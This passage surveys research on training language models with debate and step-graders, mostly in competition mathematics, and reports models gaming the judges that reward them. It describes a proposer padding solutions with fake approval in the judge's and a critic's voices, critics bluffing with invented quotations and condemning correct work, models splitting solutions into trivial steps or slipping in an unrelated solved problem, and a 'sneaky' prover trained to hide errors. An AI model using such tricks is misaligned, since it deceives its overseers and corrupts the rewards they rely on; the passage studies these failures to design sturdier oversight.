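They measured the judge's agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

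(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Unlike the proposer's score, it falls whichever debater fools the judge. Here is how it behaves for three imaginary judges of the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's score | Coefficient |
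|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75% | 0.63 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 94% | 0.29 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 21% | 0.28 |

In the real runs without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily as the score and the proposer's accuracy diverged, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward used the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the known answers.

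### Why staying near the peak matters more

A gain of two percentage points is modest, and it would matter little if developers could stop each run when accuracy peaked. But they can't find the peak without known answers, and if they had those they would train on them directly. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is easy to maintain as well as code that passes its tests. A developer who trains such an agent on a judge's opinion of its code will see the score rise whether the code is getting better or worse. A run that continued too long without a critic lost much of what it had gained, while accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic.

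The critic may not be the only reason that judge hacking was delayed. Kenton and colleagues made the adjustments to the model four times smaller in debate training to keep it stable, and only half of the examples trained the proposer. Slower learning could delay judge hacking by itself. They also matched earlier versions of each debater against later versions of the other, and neither was clearly improving after about 40% of the training, which suggests that the debaters had settled into a fairly stable way of playing.

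### What the proposer wrote when nobody answered

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time, while the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to find how many different orders the secretary might type the rest in.

A proposer trained without a critic answered 128 to a problem about a secretary typing a pile of letters. The right answer is 704. The proposer counted the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain, assuming that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and go straight to the top of the pile. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive when the pile is half finished. The judge accepted the proposer's answer. The proposer had padded its solution with approving remarks in the voices of the judge and a nonexistent critic,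 such as "Bob: OK, sounds right" and "Correct. Easy win."

About 90% of solutions contained such impersonations 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also wrote with unjustified authority and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the impersonations did not appear, although the proposer still took shortcuts.

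These tricks carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model that learned from known answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. They suggest that a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn to fool the judge on a few problems and then do the same on many others.

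### A weaker judge and one more turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly fooled this judge. Adding a critique helped, and adding the proposer's rebuttal helped further. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and only a critique.

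The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that rebuttals did not improve a judge's labels, but it did not study training. A rebuttal seems most useful when the judge can't recognise a bad critique without help.

With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations, accused the proposer of misreading the question and put its claims in capital letters. When only the critic spoke after the solution, this often swayed the judge, even though the judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language. When the proposer could reply, it did so in much the same style, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues count this as tentative evidence for longer debates, although neither debater behaved as they had hoped.

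### Models told to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. Early in training it followed the instruction, though not always skilfully; one solution contained the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions.

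This also happened without a critic, so the reward alone was enough to override the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call the test relatively mild, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change than one that had only been told to deceive.

The critic also stopped following instructions that conflicted with its reward. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved the same way when the prompt asked for the strongest case against the solution.

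### What didn't work

Several simpler ideas failed to prevent judge hacking:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge chose the better of two attempts at the same problem. The proposer learned to fool it even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to write short, numbered steps that would be easy to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the model spent effort on the format that it would otherwise have spent on the mathematics.
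- **Draws.** Debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.
- **Frozen critics.** The same was true of critics that did not learn alongside the proposer.

The failure of the numbered steps is a reason for caution about breaking arguments into small steps, which help a judge only if the proposer can still reason well while writing them.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using known answers while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore be more accurate than the judge and still struggle to persuade it. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to its arguments.

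### Why the critic needed a word limit

Because early critics had won simply by writing more, Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A critic can expose a real flaw in a hundred words. In one problem, the proposer calculated the smallest possible value of an expression at a point that the problem's conditions ruled out. The critic said so in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. On another problem, the critic objected to how a correct solution handled a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

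The length limit prevents the critic from overwhelming the judge, but subtler errors take longer to explain, so an honest critic that has found one may not have room to show why it matters. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, training on debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

### A critic that condemned everything

They contrast their results with those of another group that also trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026. That group used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters for both debaters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic attacked the proposer's solution once. The longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

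The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate led to a final accuracy between that of training without a critic and that of training on known answers, as the researchers had hoped. These were single runs, though, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the no-critic prompts.

The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. After about 50 steps of training on the longer debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticise every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer debate, its early turns said that the solution seemed correct, and its final turn condemned the solution when the proposer could no longer answer. The same tactic misled a stronger judge more slowly.

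The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it had no incentive to be honest about a good one, and it always had the last word. They proposed either penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer could show that a criticism was unfounded, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether these changes would make the game robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

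Both features were also present in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge's agreement with the truth held up. They can't be the whole explanation, so the other differences between the experiments matter too:

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Solved about two thirds of the problems itself | A much smaller model than the debaters |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 570 words |
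| Problems | Still hard for the proposer | Mostly within its ability already |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | Stable for much longer | Fell as the judge rejected correct answers |

Some evidence supports the first two explanations. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic started bluffing. In their early runs without a word limit, the critic dominated the debates.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the third difference. They think the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the other group had to weaken it by restricting the length of its reasoning. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions also has few real errors to find, so it may be able to win only by making unfounded criticisms. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time in otherwise identical runs.

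### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive and hard to analyse, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute. It left the models unchanged, generated many outputs and selected those that did best with the judge. For each question, it collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.

Suppose the judge ranks the 50 solutions from 1 (worst) to 50 (best). If the proposer draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the solution with rank *k* is

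(*k*/50)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/50)^*n*

The top solution has a 2% chance with *n* = 1, 18% with *n* = 10 and 33% with *n* = 20, so increasing *n* imitates stronger training. The critic selects in the same way but keeps the critique that most lowers the proposer's score, and the proposer takes this into account when choosing.

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a smaller Qwen model as the judge, on 28 questions from three sets. On the programming problems, selection without a critic led the judge to approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and on logic puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer helped more than debate did.

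Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. A follow-up analysis found that most of the gain came from averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics failed, but the two results may not conflict, because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas a model in a long training run can learn a trick that works on a fixed critic and repeat it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also say their proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

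On individual questions, selection sometimes helped a lot. In one programming problem, a walker moves at random along the branches of a tree until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the average number of steps. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In one critique, the critic tested the formula on small trees and found no counterexample, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In another, the critic tried a tree with two branches of one step each and said that the formula gives 6 when the answer should be 4, which cut that chance to zero. The correct answer is 5, so both the formula and the critic were wrong.

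### A bad label can be a good reward

In the Qwen experiment, the proposer improved while the judge became less reliable. This is possible because a proposer can learn from a judge that makes mistakes if right answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, as Arcadia Alignment's researchers also point out.

Of the three imaginary judges in the earlier table, the one fooled by the proposer gives the correct verdict on 74 of the 100 answers, and the one fooled by the critic on only 49, about as many as a coin toss would get. But the second judge gives the proposer a stronger reason to be right, because a right answer improves the chance of acceptance by more. It accepts 29% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, a difference of about 25 percentage points, while the first judge accepts 99% and 83%, a difference of about 15.

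The Qwen experiment's training method took eight attempts at the same problem and subtracted their average reward from each attempt's reward. If a harsh critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect.

The training signal disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, since right and wrong answers then get the same score. It can also become biased. For example, if unfounded criticism works best against correct solutions that use unusual methods, the proposer would learn to avoid those methods even where they are better.

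Kenton and colleagues also used the same model, with different prompts, as both critic and proposer. Developers can discard the critic's speeches after training, but the model that answers users has still practised inventing errors to win. It is still unknown whether this practice affects how the model behaves in other settings, and Kenton and colleagues list deception as a subject for future work.

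## Does a right answer show that the reasoning was sound?

In most of these experiments, the judge ruled on whether the final answer was right, which doesn't test the reasoning. Here is a solution to the equation 10 − (*x* − 3) = 4:

| Line | What the solution says | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − *x* − 3 = 4 | Removing the brackets should give + 3 |
| 2 | 10 − *x* = 4 − 3 = 1 | Moving − 3 to the other side should add 3 |
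| 3 | *x* = 9 | None |

The answer is right because the second mistake undoes the first. A reward for right answers would give this solution full marks and reinforce both mistakes. The next problem may involve only one of them. For example, a model that works out 10 − (5 − 3) using the method in line 1 gets 2 instead of 8.

To score the lines, a grader has to decide what counts as a mistake. Line 2 is true, since 10 − *x* equals 1, but it doesn't follow from line 1. The grader will find one mistake if it checks whether each line is true, and two if it checks whether each line follows from the one before.

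### Right answers with bad reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems. The solutions came from two models trained with rewards for right answers. The models got 117 answers right, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those cases. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 answers right, but none of those solutions was sound. The standard was strict, since spotting a pattern without proving it counted as a flaw.

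Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning by type. In one type, a bad method gives the right answer by numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, the mistake doesn't affect the answer, such as when a model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*. In a "miracle step", the right result appears after lines that don't lead to it.

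Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made a small model answer without any reasoning. Its 64 most likely guesses included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems on which its solutions had other kinds of flaws.

Stronger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only by bad reasoning. On these problems, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, gave 25, 12 of them with flawed reasoning.

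### Why one flaw doesn't settle the answer

When the judge in a debate has to rule on the final answer, finding a flaw in the argument isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues, whose judge had this task, point out that a judge who has spotted a flaw can no longer trust the proposer's answer, but the answer may still be right. The judge then has to solve the problem independently, which is much harder than confirming one mistake and may be beyond a weak judge. Debate is supposed to spare the judge this work, because a single flaw is enough to defeat an argument.

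In Guo and colleagues' figures, 88 of the 146 solutions had flawed reasoning, and 59 of those 88 still had the right answer. A judge who declared the answer wrong after finding a flaw would have been mistaken 67% of the time.

If the judge rules on the reasoning rather than the answer, one confirmed flaw can decide the case. The judge then doesn't have to know the right answer, but the proposer can lose over a minor mistake, so somebody has to decide which flaws are serious enough to count.

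### Scoring each step

Early research on scoring individual reasoning steps used school math word problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, and treated every step from there on as incorrect. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether a solution is correct so far.

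| What the model learned from | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions and step scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The choice of training affected the reasoning more than the answers. The figures in the last column are uncertain, though, because the checkers often disagreed. They were 2.1% and 0.5% when only mistakes that both checkers saw were counted, and 22.8% and 7.1% when mistakes that either checker saw were counted.

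The scores of a grader trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training on those scores reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. A grader trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. On recent school and competition exams, a model wrote 100 solutions to each question and each grader picked the best. The step grader's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

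Multiplication penalises long solutions, as it did the 20-step arguments about the code change. More importantly, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Do step scores resist exploitation?

Researchers usually test a step grader by asking it to find errors or to rank good solutions above bad ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests don't directly show how the grader behaves when somebody optimises solutions against its scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on step scores alone. Its scores became nearly perfect, but its accuracy on competition problems stayed below 4%.

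Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a grader to score each step of a solution without using human labels or known answers. A model checked every step 16 times, and the majority verdict became that step's label. This grader was slightly better at finding errors than one trained on labels from a model that could see the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the correct answer distracted the labelling model, which approved flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong.

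They then used such graders to train a seven-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems when the grader wrote out its reasons for each step, and 44.1% when the grader gave only verdicts on the steps. Training on known answers gave 43.9%, so most of the gain over that method depended on the written reasons.

The successful reward used only the grader's overall verdict, which it gave after checking the steps. Rahman and colleagues also tried adding the step scores directly:

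0.4 × (steps marked correct ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × (overall verdict)

The verdict is 1 if the grader accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it, but a rejected solution still earns 0.4 times the fraction of its steps that are correct. A rejected four-step solution with one wrong step therefore earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the correct part into 19 trivial steps, the same wrong solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Models learned to do this. When another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, they learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

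A third trick worked even when the reward depended only on the verdict. Models added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the grader judged that one instead. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. Kenton and colleagues tried numbered steps without success, which likewise shows that a format meant to help the judge doesn't by itself prevent judge hacking.

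Mang and colleagues scored the whole solution against criteria written for each problem, with penalties for faults such as miracle steps. This reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with rewarding right answers. When each model had 1,024 attempts at every problem in a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one right answer backed by sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

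Even sound reasoning is of little use to a judge who can't follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to get right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

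Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover practised two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned the most for right solutions that convinced the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned the most for wrong solutions that did so.

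The sneaky solutions then became training material for the next verifier. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those it had written before training. But it remained less accurate than a prover trained only to get right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting the model reason freely and then write a separate proof for the reader.

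The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although the study that measured this had design flaws. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

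The game needs known answers to decide which solutions are right. A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a known one, so a proof grader has to learn what a good proof looks like.

### A grader for proofs and a grader for criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a grader at the Chinese company DeepSeek and used it to train a model that writes proofs. They started with 17,503 competition problems:

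1. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.
2. A grader learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its score.
3. Mathematicians rated the grader's lists, and a second grader learned from these ratings to check whether the faults were real and justified the score.
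4. The first grader trained again, with the second grader's rating included in its reward.
5. A proof-writing model trained on the first grader's scores.

Without the second check, the first grader's reward depended only on the score it predicted. If the mathematicians had given a proof 0.5 because of a gap in step 5, the grader could invent an error in step 2, predict 0.5 and receive full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore used the reward

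*R* = *R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*_meta

where *s*′ is the grader's score, *s* is the mathematicians' score and *R*_meta is the second grader's rating of the listed faults. *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies its parts, a right score with only invented faults earns little or nothing. The average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

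Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. Unlike a critic in a debate, the first model earns no reward for condemning a good proof.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which it calculated in the same way as the grader's reward. If the second grader fully approves the reasons given, the rewards are:

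| Proof's actual score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A model that detects a flaw in its proof earns a higher reward by reporting the flaw, and a higher one still by fixing it. But the rule doesn't reward the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If the model assigns its proof a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, it maximises its expected reward by claiming a score of 1, as under the linear scoring rule discussed earlier.

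As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the second check to confirm any faults. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct and became training material. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely. Its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but repeated checks by one model can all miss the same error.

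For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in its other proofs.

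### When a computer checks every step

The proof-checking language Lean does not need a grader's opinion, because it accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it. It would reject line 1 of the equation at the start of this section, even though the answer is right.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Michael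 Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

At one line per second, a person would need more than six months without a break to read 17 million lines, and would make about 17 mistakes if they misjudged one line in a million. The program doesn't need to be more intelligent than that reader, but it checks every line, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. Obfuscation doesn't help a flawed proof either, because the program rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem is therefore established, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

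This guarantee covers only the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a customer's balance never falls below zero after a refund. If the formal statement treats the balance as a natural number, the proof is trivial, because Lean's natural numbers can't be negative and 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the real program keeps the balance from going negative. People also have to check that the proof doesn't add assumptions of its own.

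The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement, and mathematicians agree on what its terms mean, but most arguments have no such statement. Nobody has a formal definition of a sound medical study or a relevant experiment, and whether "the change opens no security hole" is true depends on what attackers might try. A person could write such claims as assumptions in Lean, which would check what follows from them but not whether they are true.

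Some systems apply automatic checks to parts of an argument. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes having a program check each step of a task against a declared description of the step's inputs and outputs. The check doesn't rely on a learned grader that a model could fool. But it can confirm that a step returned a date, for example, without confirming that the date was right.
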